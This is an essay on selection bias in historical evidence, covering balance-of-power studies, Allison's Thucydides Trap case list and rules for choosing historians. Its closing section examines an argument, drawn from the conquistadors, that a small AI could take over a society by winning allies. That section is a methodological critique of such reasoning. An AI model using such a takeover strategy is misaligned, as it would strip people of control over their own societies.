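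His fellow historian Samuel Eliot Morison accepted that Beard had misstated few facts and had not garbled his quotations. But he complained, in a passage Darnton quotes, that Beard had built his case "by ingenious arrangement and selection". Morison could see this because he had written the navy's history of the war and knew a great deal that Beard had left out. A reader who knew only Beard's book could have checked every quotation and still missed the problem.

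## Choosing the list of cases: ancient state systems and the Thucydides's Trap

Morison could fault Beard's choice of documents because he knew what Beard had left out. Readers of a study that counts wars or alliances likewise need to know which events are missing from its list, and they cannot learn this from the percentages. Two well-known studies depend heavily on their lists. William Wohlforth and eight colleagues tested the theory of balancing on state systems outside modern Europe. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, counted how often a rising power and a ruling power have gone to war.

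### Eight studies outside modern Europe

Levy and Thompson's count of European coalitions could not establish Waltz's claim that states balance everywhere. Waltz wrote in 1993 that hegemony, the dominance of a state system by one of its members, leads to balance, and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Wohlforth's team tested the claim as Waltz stated it, and published the results in 2007 in an article, *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History*, and a book, *The Balance of Power in World History*. In the book, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) explain that scholars had developed the theory from European evidence. More European evidence could count against the theory, or support it for Europe, but could not show that it held anywhere else.

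The team therefore chose systems that few international relations scholars knew well. The table lists the book's eight case studies and what happened in each.

| System | Period | Did one power come to dominate? |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BCE | Yes, Assyria |
| Greek city-states and Persia | Fifth century BCE | Persia ruled western Asia but failed to conquer mainland Greece |
| Greek states and the Mediterranean | Around 201–200 BCE | Yes, Rome, within a few decades |
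| Northern India | About 600–232 BCE | Yes, the Maurya empire |
| China | Up to 221 BCE | Yes, Qin |
| Rome and its neighbours | The Republic and after | Yes, Rome |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 CE | Aztecs and Incas in their regions, then Spain in much of the continent |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 CE | China, more by rank and tribute than by conquest |

The editors write that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". Outcomes alone would have refuted the theory at once, so they also asked whether states had tried to balance and been overwhelmed. They counted an alliance as balancing only if its members meant to restrain the state that might dominate the whole system, a rule that excludes Bavaria's treaty with France in 1805.

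They give several reasons why balancing might fail. Threatened states are tempted to pass the buck, and a rising power can exploit this by offering some of them a share of the spoils. Rulers often can't tell which of several ambitious states is the real danger, and by weakening an old hegemon they may help a new one rise. Copying a stronger rival's army or tax system means confronting people at home who would lose from the change. Where a conqueror governs well, each conquest helps pay for the next.

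The eight studies are not fully independent tests, because Rome appears in two of them and the Greeks in two. But Assyria, the Mauryas, Qin and Rome, each in a different region, succeeded largely independently of one another. These four cases are enough to refute the claim that balancing reliably prevents hegemony, but not to establish how often balancing fails.

### Why Europe kept supplying cases

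Once one state conquers the rest of its system, the contests over dominance end and scholars have no more coalitions to study. Theories of balancing draw so many of their cases from Europe partly because no state ever conquered all of it, which is a form of survivorship bias.

Suppose that 100 state systems each face up to five bids for dominance, and that each bid has a 40% chance of success. (The numbers are invented.) After five rounds, 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of the systems, or about 8, are still divided. In those eight, balancing has a perfect record of five out of five. But the 100 systems together faced

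100 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + 0.6⁴) ≈ 231

bids, of which about 92 succeeded. A scholar who lived in one of the eight surviving systems and studied its long, well-documented diplomacy would conclude that balancing always works, when it fails 40% of the time.

Europe defeated the Habsburgs, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany twice, so it resembles one of the eight, but this doesn't prove that it was merely lucky. Russia and the United States entered the European system from its edges and helped oppose states at its centre, and the editors treat the arrival of new powers as a real obstacle to hegemony. The European record alone can't show whether the system was good at balancing or lucky.

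In Japan's case, the conclusion depends on when the period studied ends. For about a century after 1467, no Japanese warlord could dominate the others, and a scholar writing in 1560 could have cited Japan in support of balance-of-power theory. Between 1568 and 1590, however, two warlords in succession united the country.

The list of ancient systems may be biased in the opposite direction. Assyrian kings had accounts of their campaigns carved in stone, and much of what we know about the states that Qin conquered comes from historians who served the next dynasty. Systems that no empire united may have left fewer records and attracted fewer historians. If so, a list of well-documented ancient systems will include too many that ended in empire. In the book's conclusion, the editors partly guarded against this by counting how many decades each distribution of power lasted in a larger dataset.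 But this count gives the most weight to the distributions that lasted longest. An empire that survives for 300 years adds thirty decades of hegemony, although hegemony arose only once.

### Are the last few centuries enough?

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist at Cambridge, criticised the article in 2009 in *The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* Aissaoui (2026), in the Helsinki dissertation *A Regional International System or an International Society of States?*, associates her comment with the view that the last few hundred years are enough for understanding the theory. There is a respectable case for this limit, because city-states, tribes and sprawling empires differ from modern states in how they raise armies and keep track of one another. If the theory is about modern states, Assyria does not refute it, just as Bolivia did not refute Skocpol's account of revolution in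 old agrarian monarchies.

In the book, the team responds to a restriction of this kind. They argued that because Waltz and others had claimed the theory held across time, only evidence from across time could test it. In all the systems they chose, each state had to take the others' behaviour into account, which is the usual definition of a state system. They also noted that the world after the Cold War, with one state far ahead of the rest, had no precedent in modern European history. A theorist who accepts only that history as evidence therefore has little basis for predicting that other states will balance against the United States.

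I don't see how defenders of the universal claim can answer this. Limiting the theory to the last few centuries creates another problem, because it means testing the theory largely on one system, which scholars study so closely partly because it stayed divided.

Aissaoui objects to the restriction for a different reason. He finds that rulers in the Near East of the second millennium BCE did balance, with rival great kings competing for the loyalty of small buffer kingdoms. He also criticizes an earlier survey by Adam Watson, which denied that ancient states balanced, for concentrating on the first millennium, when Assyria dominated, and passing over the second, when several empires coexisted. The same criticism could be made of the Middle Eastern chapter in the 2007 book, which covers 900–600 BCE. *The Power Configuration Sequence*, which codes the distribution of power in the region every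 ten years from 1500 to 700 BCE, finds that systems with several great powers and systems with one were both common. Whether a scholar finds balance or hegemony in the region can therefore depend on the dates chosen.

Evidence that rulers tried to balance is compatible with evidence that one of them won anyway. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (Nexon 2009), a review of four books on the subject, concludes that a balance is not the normal condition of international politics. In a blog post about the review, Nexon adds that a weak version of the theory might survive if its supporters stopped using the pressure to balance to predict the result. That version would fit most of the evidence, but it would no longer predict whether a balance will form.

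### Twelve wars in sixteen rivalries

The Athenian historian Thucydides wrote that the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta made war inevitable. Allison named the "Thucydides's Trap" after that sentence and applied the idea to China and the United States. China Heritage's *Watching China Watching* traces the thesis to an article he wrote for the *Financial Times* in August 2012. His 2017 book, *Destined for War*, relies on the *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a list compiled by his team at Harvard's Belfer Center. It contains 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

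| | Ruling power | Rising power | Outcome | Did any of the wars begin between them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Portugal | Spain | No war | – |
| 2 | France | Habsburgs | War | Yes |
| 3 | Habsburgs | Ottoman Empire | War | Yes |
| 4 | Habsburgs | Sweden | War | No, in Bohemia, 1618 |
| 5 | Dutch Republic | England | War | Yes |
| 6 | France | Britain | War | Yes |
| 7 | Britain | France | War | Yes |
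| 8 | Britain and France | Russia | War | No, between Russia and the Ottomans, 1853 |
| 9 | France | Germany | War | Yes |
| 10 | China and Russia | Japan | War | Yes |
| 11 | Britain | United States | No war | – |
| 12 | Britain, with France and Russia | Germany | War | No, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, 1914 |
| 13 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Germany | War | No, between Germany and Poland, 1939 |
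| 14 | United States | Japan | War | Yes |
| 15 | United States | Soviet Union | No war | – |
| 16 | Britain and France | Germany, since the 1990s | No war | – |

In his early newspaper articles, Allison counted 11 wars in 15 cases. By 2015, in the Belfer Center's *Thucydides Trap*, the count was 12 of 16, and it has stayed there. The later list replaces one case from 2015, the Soviet Union and Japan in the 1970s and 1980s, with Portugal and Spain in the 1490s. Both cases were peaceful, so the rate remained 75%.

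Readers easily turn this figure into a base rate, the frequency of an outcome across a set of similar cases. Cato Unbound's *Maintaining America's Position Is the Real Goal* (2018) cites Allison's work as showing that a peaceful transition occurs in only 25% of relevant cases. But Allison's list covers threats to displace a ruling power, and some of the challengers failed. The Cold War, for example, is one of the four peaceful cases, although the Soviet Union never displaced the United States.

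### How the team found its cases

According to the Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology*, the team began with broad histories by William Langer, William McNeill, A. J. P. Taylor, Brendan Simms and Paul Kennedy, and with political science surveys by Robert Gilpin and Jack Levy. The researchers noted every competition between major rising and ruling powers that these scholars identified, then compared the scholars' views with leading accounts of each case. Where interpretations differed significantly, the team used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to decide between them. They chose not to offer original interpretations.

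Naming the histories and the referee is more than most authors do, and it is roughly what Lustick asked for. The choice of referee is weaker, because the volumes of *The New Cambridge Modern History* appeared between 1957 and 1979 and can't reflect the past few decades of research on, for example, 1914.

The team answers the charge of selection bias by saying that it looked for every case and did not draw a sample. It cites a handbook of political methodology for the principle that the standard problems of selection bias do not arise when scholars study the entire universe of cases. The principle is sound, but nobody has a register of power shifts to check the list against. The team's universe consists of the shifts that historians described as contests, and historians are more likely to describe a shift that way if it led to war. Gilpin's book also sets out a theory in which power shifts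 lead to great wars, so he had a reason to notice the ones that did.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there were 40 power shifts, of which 15 ended in war. If historians described 12 of those 15 as contests between a rising and a ruling power, but only 4 of the 25 peaceful ones, even a diligent team would find war in 12 of 16 cases, or 75%, when the true rate was 15 in 40, or 38%.

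Students and faculty at NYU have replicated the project with the same method and literature. This is a useful check on the team's coding, but it can't reveal power shifts missing from that literature.

### The critics' objections

In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Hanania objects to unclear definitions, selection bias and the list's omission of other causes of war. *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* adds problems of measurement and a poorly specified causal mechanism. The Belfer Center partly concedes the point about measurement, acknowledging that scholars do not agree on how to measure national power and cannot avoid judgements about culture and statecraft.

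Joseph Nye, Allison's colleague at Harvard, raised more specific doubts in 2017. Britain was the leading world power in the mid-nineteenth century, yet it did not fight to stop Prussia from creating a powerful German empire. Britain did fight Germany in 1914, and Nye asked whether this should count as one case or two. He also argued that the First World War was not simply a British response to German growth, since Germany feared Russia's growth.

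Allison accounts for wars that others started by arguing that when a rising power threatens a ruling one, crises that governments would otherwise contain, such as the murder of an archduke, can set off a chain of reactions. This is plausible for 1914, and Britain's guarantee to Poland in 1939 was certainly aimed at Germany. The argument is weaker for the Thirty Years' War, which had already lasted twelve years when Sweden landed in Germany.

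The team invites suggestions for missing cases and says that a second phase will look for more, including regional rivalries and contests among lesser powers. Allison agrees with his critics about the size of the list. Hanania notes that an appendix to the book, "Seven Straw Men", includes the complaint that the data set is too small. Allison replies that he wanted to explore a phenomenon, not to supply data for statisticians. That is a fair description of a set of case studies, but it doesn't fit well with the prominence he gives to the number of wars. *War with China* remarks on his "constant reminders" that 12 of the 16 cases ended in war.

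### Counting again

A critic who accepts only wars that began between the rivals themselves would object to four entries: Sweden, the Crimean War, 1914 and 1939. That leaves eight wars instead of 12. If the critic drops the four rivalries from the list, the rate is 8 out of 12, or 67%. If the critic keeps them as rivalries that did not produce a war of their own, it is 8 out of 16, or 50%. However, someone who drops Britain and Germany in 1914 because Germany's real fear was Russia should probably add Germany and Russia, as a ruling and a rising power on the Continent. They also went to war, so adding them would raise the rate again.

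The clearest example of double counting is the Second World War, which is counted as two cases. Merging them gives 11 wars in 15 cases, or 73%. A stricter critic could also merge Germany's two wars with Britain into one case, and the two entries for Britain and France into another, which would leave 9 wars in 13 cases, or 69%.

The team also lumps events together. Its single entry for the Habsburgs and the Ottomans lists three wars or sets of wars between 1526 and 1699. Giving each its own entry would produce 14 wars in 18 cases, or 78%. The Habsburgs are the rising power in the entry for France, whose wars lasted until 1559, and the ruling power in the entry for the Ottomans, whose wars began in 1526. They therefore count as both rising and ruling for 33 years, while France and the Ottomans were allies against them.

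To account for omitted rivalries, the critic can add two peaceful cases: Nye's example of Britain and Germany in the nineteenth century, and the rivalry between the Soviet Union and Japan from the 2015 list. The rate of war becomes 12 of 18, or 67%. Bringing it down to 50% would take eight added peaceful cases in total, including these two.

Ricochet's *China and the Thucydides Trap* proposes splitting the list at the invention of the atomic bomb. On the current list, 12 of the 14 earlier rivalries ended in war and neither of the two later ones did.

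| Inclusion rule | Wars | Cases | War rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Drop rivalries whose war began elsewhere | 8 | 12 | 67% |
| Keep those rivalries but count them as peaceful | 8 | 16 | 50% |
| Count each long struggle once | 9 | 13 | 69% |
| Split the Habsburg–Ottoman wars into three | 14 | 18 | 78% |
| Add two omitted peaceful rivalries | 12 | 18 | 67% |
| Before the atomic bomb | 12 | 14 | 86% |
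| After the atomic bomb | 0 | 2 | 0% |

Most of these rules leave the rate between a half and four fifths, so the finding that such rivalries often led to war does not depend on one doubtful entry. Separating the cases before and after the arrival of nuclear weapons makes by far the largest difference, and this rule is also the most relevant to two nuclear powers. Only two cases fall in the later period, though, which is very little evidence. If the chance of war were still 75%, two peaceful outcomes in a row would happen 0.25 × 0.25 = 6% of the time. With the three later cases on the 2015 list, the figure would be under 2%. Replacing the Soviet Union and Japan with Portugal and Spain left the headline rate unchanged but weakened the evidence that nuclear weapons had made a difference.

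### What sixteen cases can support

Even if the 16 cases were independent draws from a single process, a standard 95% interval for the chance of war, based on 12 wars in 16 cases, would run from about 51% to 90%. The cases are not independent, because the same states recur and one war can affect the next. Like historians who share sources, they provide less information than the same number of independent cases would. If the correlation between any two outcomes were 0.1, the 16 cases would be equivalent to 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.1) = 6.4 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 37% to 94%. Nobody knows the real correlation, and the interval doesn't account for cases that the team missed. The list can support the claim that war between rising and ruling powers has been common and avoidable, but not the claim that the United States and China have a 75% chance of war.

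The rate also depends on how long each rivalry lasts. Suppose that two neighbouring great powers have a 2% chance of going to war in any year, whether or not one of them is rising. The chance of at least one war is 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% over 20 years, 76% over 70 years, which is about the same as Allison's figure, and 97% over the 173 years of the Habsburg–Ottoman entry. The choice of start date can also turn a peaceful case into a war. According to the team's own summary of Portugal and Spain, Portugal had fought Castile and Aragon for five years in the 1470s. If the entry began in that decade, the count would be 13 wars in 16 cases.

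Allison's team chose cases in which a power was rising, so it selected on the supposed cause, which is safer than selecting on the outcome. But its list contains no pairs of great powers in which neither was gaining on the other. Without the war rate for such pairs over periods of similar length, a researcher can't tell whether a rising rival makes war more likely. The team also reports that only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet its criteria, so most wars had other origins.

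## Rules for using historians' work, tried on published studies

Allison's team named the histories it relied on and the one it used to settle disagreements between them. The Danish political scientists Jørgen Møller and Svend-Erik Skaaning go further in *The Ulysses Principle* (2021) and propose that scholars fix their rules for choosing historians before they read for evidence. They name the idea after the Greek hero whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

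The framework is meant to reduce confirmation bias and convenience sampling. A political scientist's convenience sample is often whatever is in English and easy to get, or another political scientist's summary. Under the framework's three criteria, scholars should check that a historian uses a concept in the same sense they do, consider the historian's theoretical position, and use up-to-date evidence. The first criterion matters because a historian who writes that Britain "balanced" between France and Austria may mean that it avoided taking sides. In his Broadstreet post, Møller adds that scholars should prefer specific concepts to loose ones and give a page number for every factual claim.

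Møller and Skaaning complain that scholars had done little to specify how to sift a large body of historical writing. This is a fair criticism of Lustick, whose strategies help researchers deal with rival accounts they have already selected, but don't help them choose which five of two hundred books on 1914 to use.

The criteria can conflict, as when an older book defines its terms much as the theorist does and a newer one does not. Møller leaves researchers to decide which guideline matters most in a given project, so they regain some of the freedom the rules took away. Suppose again that each account of an event has a 40% chance of favouring the theory. If a rule picks out one historian in advance, the chance of finding support stays at 40%. If the newest account and the one with the best-matched definitions are by different historians, and the theorist ranks the criteria after reading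 both, the chance rises to 1 − 0.6² = 64%. The theorist therefore has to rank the criteria in advance too.

Møller's advice to read historians widely before settling on a hypothesis makes this harder, because a scholar who has done so already knows which historians would help the theory and can write a rule that includes them. It would be safer to form the theory by reading widely about some cases, then write down the rules and test the theory on cases whose historians the scholar has not yet read.

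### Four questions for a reviewer

Reviewers for political science journals seldom know enough history to judge whether an author chose historians well. Møller (2019), in *Feet of Clay?*, suggests four simpler questions. Do the historical claims rest mainly on historians or on other social scientists? Is the cited work fairly recent? Does the author recognise that historians disagree, and try to decide between them? Do the citations include page numbers? Møller treats a bad answer as a warning sign, not as a reason to reject the article.

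He tried the questions on two articles about the rise of Europe. Salter (2015) argued that medieval states resembled companies owned by shareholders, because political power came bundled with property rights. Salter cites six authorities, without page numbers, for the claim that such states existed. Only two are historians, one general and one legal, and their books date from 1975 and 1983.

Salter and Young (2018) built on the German historian Otto Hintze's claim, from around 1930, that assemblies with two chambers resisted absolute rule better than those with three. They give page numbers, but their evidence on how the assemblies worked comes mainly from old histories, some written in the 1920s and 1930s, and they take Hintze's two types as given.

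Møller complains that readers can't tell whether historians still accept the two articles' descriptions of medieval Europe. He doesn't show that either article is wrong.

The second article also shows a weakness in the preference for historians. Møller prefers them because they are less likely to have selected their evidence to support one central theory. By that reasoning, it should count against Salter and Young that they took Hintze's argument from Thomas Ertman, a political scientist. But Møller admits in a note that Ertman's reading is very convincing, and that Ertman corrected Hintze's misclassification of Castile. A reviewer who applied the question mechanically would have sent Salter and Young back to Hintze's account, which is worse than Ertman's.

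### Who appointed the bishops?

Møller and Skaaning later examined a much more ambitious article, *From Investiture to Worms* (2023), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita. It is about the Investiture Controversy of 1075–1122, a quarrel between popes and lay rulers over who could appoint bishops. Three agreements called concordats ended the quarrel, two in 1107 for England and France and one at Worms in 1122 for the Holy Roman Empire.

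The article argues that the concordats gave kings and emperors new bargaining power in rich dioceses, where a ruler who rejected a candidate could collect the revenue while the post was empty. This gave rulers a reason to encourage economic growth and popes a reason to hold it back.

In *Getting the Context Right in Quantitative Historical Analysis*, Møller and Skaaning (2024) find that medieval historians tell nearly the opposite story. Lay rulers had controlled the appointment of bishops for centuries before 1075, and emperors appointed 12 of the 25 popes between 955 and 1057. Church reformers challenged this arrangement. The Concordat of Worms was mainly a victory for them, because it required the Church to elect bishops and left the emperor with something like a veto.

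The Bueno de Mesquitas had already argued that the concordats need not have strengthened rulers overall, only in richer dioceses relative to poorer ones. Møller and Skaaning answer that rulers lost a great deal of control in rich dioceses too. This doesn't fully answer the argument, because rulers could lose control everywhere and still lose less of it in richer dioceses.

But the defence also assumes that before the concordats the Church kept a bishopric's revenue even while the office of bishop was vacant. Evidence from England counts against this. William II left Canterbury vacant from 1089 to 1093, and by 1100, before any concordat existed, he was drawing income from three bishoprics and twelve abbeys.

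The statistics have a separate problem. The researchers classed bishops as aligned with the Church or with the ruler by searching for key words in their biographies on Wikipedia and a Catholic website. Of the 57 words that counted as lay, 11 describe a university education or the work it led to, such as "professor" and "lawyer". But medieval universities began as church institutions, and a degree became a normal step towards an important bishopric.

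Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of bishops are the king's men in rich and poor dioceses alike. Of the other bishops, 40% in rich dioceses and 10% in poor ones went to university. Using the key words, one would then classify 64% of bishops in rich dioceses as aligned with the ruler, and 46% in poor ones. The article's main prediction would seem correct even though wealth made no difference to any bishop's loyalty.

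The article also treats the concordats like modern treaties, in force everywhere from the day of signing. It counts northern Italy as covered until 1309, though emperors had almost no say over bishops there. News travelled slowly. When Anselm became archbishop of Canterbury in 1093, he did not know that the pope had banned lay investiture in 1075. He seems to have learned of it at a council in 1099.

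Some of the errors came from how the article used its sources. It takes its three ways of appointing bishops from a 1966 article by Richard Costigan but doesn't mention that Costigan dated two of them to the early Church and described strong lay control in the centuries before the quarrel. It cites the historian Jacques Le Goff for the Church's hostility to commerce, but Le Goff describes the Church growing more tolerant of merchants and interest during the period in question. It quotes a passage about Henry II's influence over elections but stops before the monks of Canterbury ignore the candidate he suggested.

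A rule against old sources would have excluded Costigan, whose account Møller and Skaaning consider broadly in line with current scholarship. The mistake was to misread Costigan, and a reviewer could have found it only by opening the article.

The table applies the four questions to all three articles, using the details that Møller and Skaaning give.

| Article | Mainly historians? | Recent work? | Rival views weighed? | Page numbers? |
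|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salter (2015) | No | No | No | No |
| Salter and Young (2018) | Mostly | No | No | Yes |
| Bueno de Mesquita and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) | Mostly | No | No | Rarely |

The questions would have produced three warnings about the 2023 article, so they are useful. But they produce almost the same warnings about the 2018 article, which Møller does not claim to have refuted. The questions can identify thin evidence, but a reviewer needs to know some history to tell whether a claim is false.

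This is a good argument for asking historians to review such articles. Møller opposes doing so because he thinks historians would be too hostile to generalisation, and that a historian of one school would be unfair to work based on another. Both risks are real, but an editor could ask a medievalist one narrow question, such as who appointed bishops before 1075, and leave the rest to political scientists. The Bueno de Mesquitas' article went through a long review that pushed them to code a lot more data, but more data could not have corrected a mistaken starting point.

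Møller has a stake in the subject because he co-wrote a 2022 book on the Church and European state formation, which the audit cites repeatedly. The audit also relies on Harold Berman's *Law and Revolution* (1983), one of the two books that Møller had called clearly dated when Salter cited them. Newer histories agree with Berman on the main point, so the correction is probably sound. Still, the chapter doesn't explain how Møller and Skaaning chose their own historical authorities.

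They wrote it for a planned book, *Social Science History*, under contract with Cambridge University Press. The book does not seem to have been published. Møller's *Curriculum Vitae*, which includes publications from 2026, does not list it, even as forthcoming. A four-page version of the audit, by Møller alone, came out in the *Journal of Politics* in 2024.

### Studying every case

Rules for choosing historians don't address bias in the choice of events. The most direct remedy for that is to study every case in a defined population, an approach called large-N qualitative analysis (N is the number of cases). The researcher states how a cause is supposed to produce an outcome, lists all the cases to which the theory should apply, and traces events in each one to see whether the cause worked as expected. The result is a proportion, such as 15 cases out of 20, supported by a case study of each.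 The approach suits rare events such as revolutions and great-power wars, because one person can study them all.

Dale Copeland, who took part in the forum on Fischer's documents, did this in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect the trade to continue, and that leaders who expect others to cut off their markets or supplies take steps that raise the risk of war. Copeland examined 40 cases, meant to cover essentially all the significant great-power crises and wars from 1790 to 1991. He concluded that economic interdependence played a moderate to strong causal role in 30 of them.

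Copeland could not leave out a war that didn't fit his theory, and his readers can see the ten cases in which trade mattered little. This improves on a book with four hand-picked chapters. But his population consists of crises and wars, so he selected on the outcome. Suppose that a collapse in trade expectations preceded each of the other 30 conflicts. If there were 60 such collapses in those two centuries, conflict followed half the time, and if there were 600, it followed 5% of the time. The 40 cases are consistent with both rates, so they can show how often trade contributed to conflict, but not how likely conflict is after such a collapse.

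A complete list of cases also doesn't solve the problem of choosing sources. Copeland used documents as well as histories, but nobody can do thorough archival work on 40 crises in half a dozen languages. As the list grows, authors read less about each case and rely more on other people's books. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, for instance, covered more than seventy transitions to democracy in notes that were usually no more than two pages each.

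In the earlier example of three accounts per event, a researcher with 40 cases will find support in about 16 of them by drawing accounts at random, but in 31, or 78%, if free to choose among them. Researchers who use these methods often regard 75–80% as a strong regularity. Nothing here suggests that Copeland chose his historians this way, but the completeness of his list doesn't rule it out. To judge that, a reader would need to know which accounts he considered for each crisis and why he preferred the ones he used.

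Close study of the cases can introduce a bias of its own. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue that states can't use nuclear threats to extract concessions. They began with 19 attempts, of which 10 had apparently succeeded. After examining those 10, they concluded that none unequivocally supported the opposing view, in some cases because the threat had really been meant to deter. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist who holds the opposing view, has disputed their coding.

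Sechser and Fuhrmann also studied the failures, but mainly to show why the threats had not worked. An even-handed researcher has to look as hard for miscoded failures as for miscoded successes. If 30% of the entries in each group belonged in the other, correcting only the successes would reduce their number from 10 to 7. Correcting both groups would leave about 10 successes, because nearly three failures would be recoded as successes.

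### Correcting for a known bias

For many questions no complete list exists, and a scholar has to use a biased one or nothing. The political scientists Andrew Little and Thomas Pepinsky argue that a biased research design can still be informative if the researcher models the bias. The idea is to treat a study's estimate *y* as the sum of a true effect, a bias and chance error. Suppose the scholar's prior belief about the effect has mean *m* and variance *τ*², the belief about the bias has mean *β* and variance *σ*², and the chance error has variance *s*². If these are independent and follow bell curves, the scholar's new best guess about the effect is

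*m* + *w*(*y* − *m* − *β*), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*² + *s*²)

Suppose a study finds that alliances lower the chance of attack by 20 percentage points. A scholar had expected no effect, give or take 10 points, and thinks such studies exaggerate by 8 points, give or take 6. If the study's chance error is 5 points, *w* is 0.62 and the scholar's new best guess is 7.5 points. A scholar who ignored the bias would estimate 16 points, and one who disregarded the study would still estimate zero. Even with an unlimited number of cases, *w* would rise only to 0.74, because uncertainty about the bias would remain.

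The same reasoning gives a simple check on Allison's list. He counted 12 wars and 4 peaceful cases, so the odds of war in his list are 3 to 1. If historians were *r* times as likely to record a power shift when it ended in war, the true odds are 3/*r*. A critic who believes that fewer than half of all power shifts ended in war therefore has to argue that historians were more than three times as likely to record the ones that did. That may well be so, but someone could investigate it, for example by listing power shifts from figures on armies and output without looking at what followed.

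The scholar also needs to know where the bias comes from. *Collider Bias in Economic History Research* recommends drawing a diagram with arrows between the suspected causes. A collider is a variable that two others both cause, and selecting cases by it can create a link between those two. For instance, historians may write about a crisis either because it led to war or because a famous statesman handled it. In a hypothetical set of 100 crises, a famous statesman handled half, and 20% of each half led to war. If historians ignore the 40 peaceful crises that no famous statesman handled, 60 remain. War followed in 10 of the 50 with a famous statesman and in all 10 of the others, so famous statesmen falsely appear to make war less likely.

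In most of the paper's ten examples, economic historians managed to overcome or reduce the bias. Diplomatic historians' choices may be harder to model, because few of them say why they chose one crisis over another. A scholar who dislikes a finding can also simply assume a large bias. It is more honest to report how large the bias would have to be to overturn the finding, as with the threefold figure for Allison, than to present one corrected number.

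### When good rules conflict

The case for preferring newer work is strongest where new evidence keeps arriving. Møller quotes the medieval historian Chris Wickham, who wrote that archaeological knowledge of early medieval Europe had grown tenfold within a couple of decades, and a hundredfold in some countries. A history written before that growth is likely to be wrong about a lot. For diplomacy, the nearest equivalent is the opening of an archive. But a new book may contain a new argument and little new evidence, and even one based on new documents can mislead. A scholar who followed the newest work on German war planning in the early 2000s would have accepted Zuber's claim that there was no Schlieffen Plan, which later research has undermined. Møller has since written an article on the preference for newer work, *When is Old too Old?* (2025).

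Agreement among historians is little help when they all depend on the same few documents. For parts of the early Middle Ages, the only first-hand written sources are a handful of laws, annals and charters, some of them copies of copies. Scholars can still make weaker claims about such periods. Wickham, for example, accepts that Gregory of Tours's sixth-century history of the Franks may be partly invented, but uses it as a guide to "the sort of things that could happen" in that society.

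Political scientists who prefer historians to social scientists are still exposed to the explanation bias that Mukharji and Zeckhauser describe. When they code a historian's causal claim into a dataset, they copy the historian's overconfidence and leave out any caveats the historian gave elsewhere in the text.

Journals add another round of selection. *Constructing our own cage* (Van Zanden 2020) compares economic history with medical research, where a trial that shows a drug working is much easier to publish than one that finds no effect. Suppose that 100 careful studies test theories against history, and 30 find clear support while 70 find mixed evidence. If journals publish 80% of the clear results and 20% of the mixed ones, they will publish 24 and 14 respectively. Clear support will then appear in 63% of published studies, compared with 30% of all the studies, even if every author followed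 every rule.

An author who follows Møller's advice will report more unclear results, which will make the article harder to publish. Møller admits that he still struggles to write up results with the proper reservations, and wonders whether his rules may hinder more than they help. Editors could reduce the publishing problem by judging an article on its case list and its rules for choosing historians before the author has coded anything, and agreeing to publish it whatever the results.

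## Historical analogies in arguments about AI risk

Political scientists have to get their work past reviewers, but much of the argument about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe takes place in blog posts, talks and strategy papers, where no editor asks how the author chose the historical cases.

Many arguments about AI risk concern superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has lived alongside such a system, so people on every side use historical analogies, arguments that a present case will resemble a past one because the two share certain features. Alarmed writers often cite conquests, while less worried ones tend to cite inventions that once frightened people and turned out well.

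A historical analogy can support a claim that something is possible or a claim that it is likely. One sound case is enough to show that a small force can overthrow an empire, but to show that small forces often do so, a writer needs a base rate that also counts the failures. For either claim, the writer must also argue that AI resembles the conqueror in the respects that mattered, because a sixteenth-century war is direct evidence only about people.

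### Three conquerors

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk to other people interested in AI, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued against what he called a simplistic model of takeover. In that model, an AI that starts in one laboratory with little money would need almost godlike technology to overpower everyone else.

Kokotajlo offered three counterexamples. Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec empire between 1519 and 1521, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca empire in the 1530s, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. The conquerors' weapons were better than their enemies' but far from invincible. Their guns took two minutes to reload, and many of Cortés's men replaced their metal armour with the Aztecs' cloth armour. Kokotajlo concluded that conquest is largely diplomatic, because a small force wins a fight,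 gains allies and uses them in the next.

He openly described how he found the cases. He already knew of Cortés and Pizarro, whom he called probably the most extreme examples. He predicted there would be others like them, and he found Albuquerque after about twenty minutes of searching online.

Correctly predicting that at least one other expedition succeeded is weak evidence of a trend. Suppose there were 40 other expeditions of the same kind. If each had only a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%. If each had an even chance, at least one success would be practically certain. Finding one therefore favours an even chance over a 5% chance by only about 1.15 to 1 (1/0.87).

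Kokotajlo doesn't need a trend, though, to refute the simplistic model in which a small group can never take over a large society unless it starts out stronger than everyone else combined. The example of Cortés is enough, provided that the usual account of it is right.

### Whose Cortés?

Kokotajlo based his first version of the argument on Wikipedia articles. Before reading a 1,400-page history, he recorded his predictions in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* so that he would not later twist the facts to fit his opinion. Few of the political scientists discussed so far took this precaution. Kokotajlo scored most of his predictions as correct, but he got the ranking of Spanish technologies wrong and found that the Aztecs were much better informed about Cortés than he had expected.

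The book was by William Prescott, an American whose histories of the conquests of Mexico and Peru appeared in 1843 and 1847. Kokotajlo chose it on Wikipedia's recommendation. He had also taken the beliefs he was checking from Wikipedia, which describes the book as a classic, so the book's agreement with them is weak evidence that they are correct.

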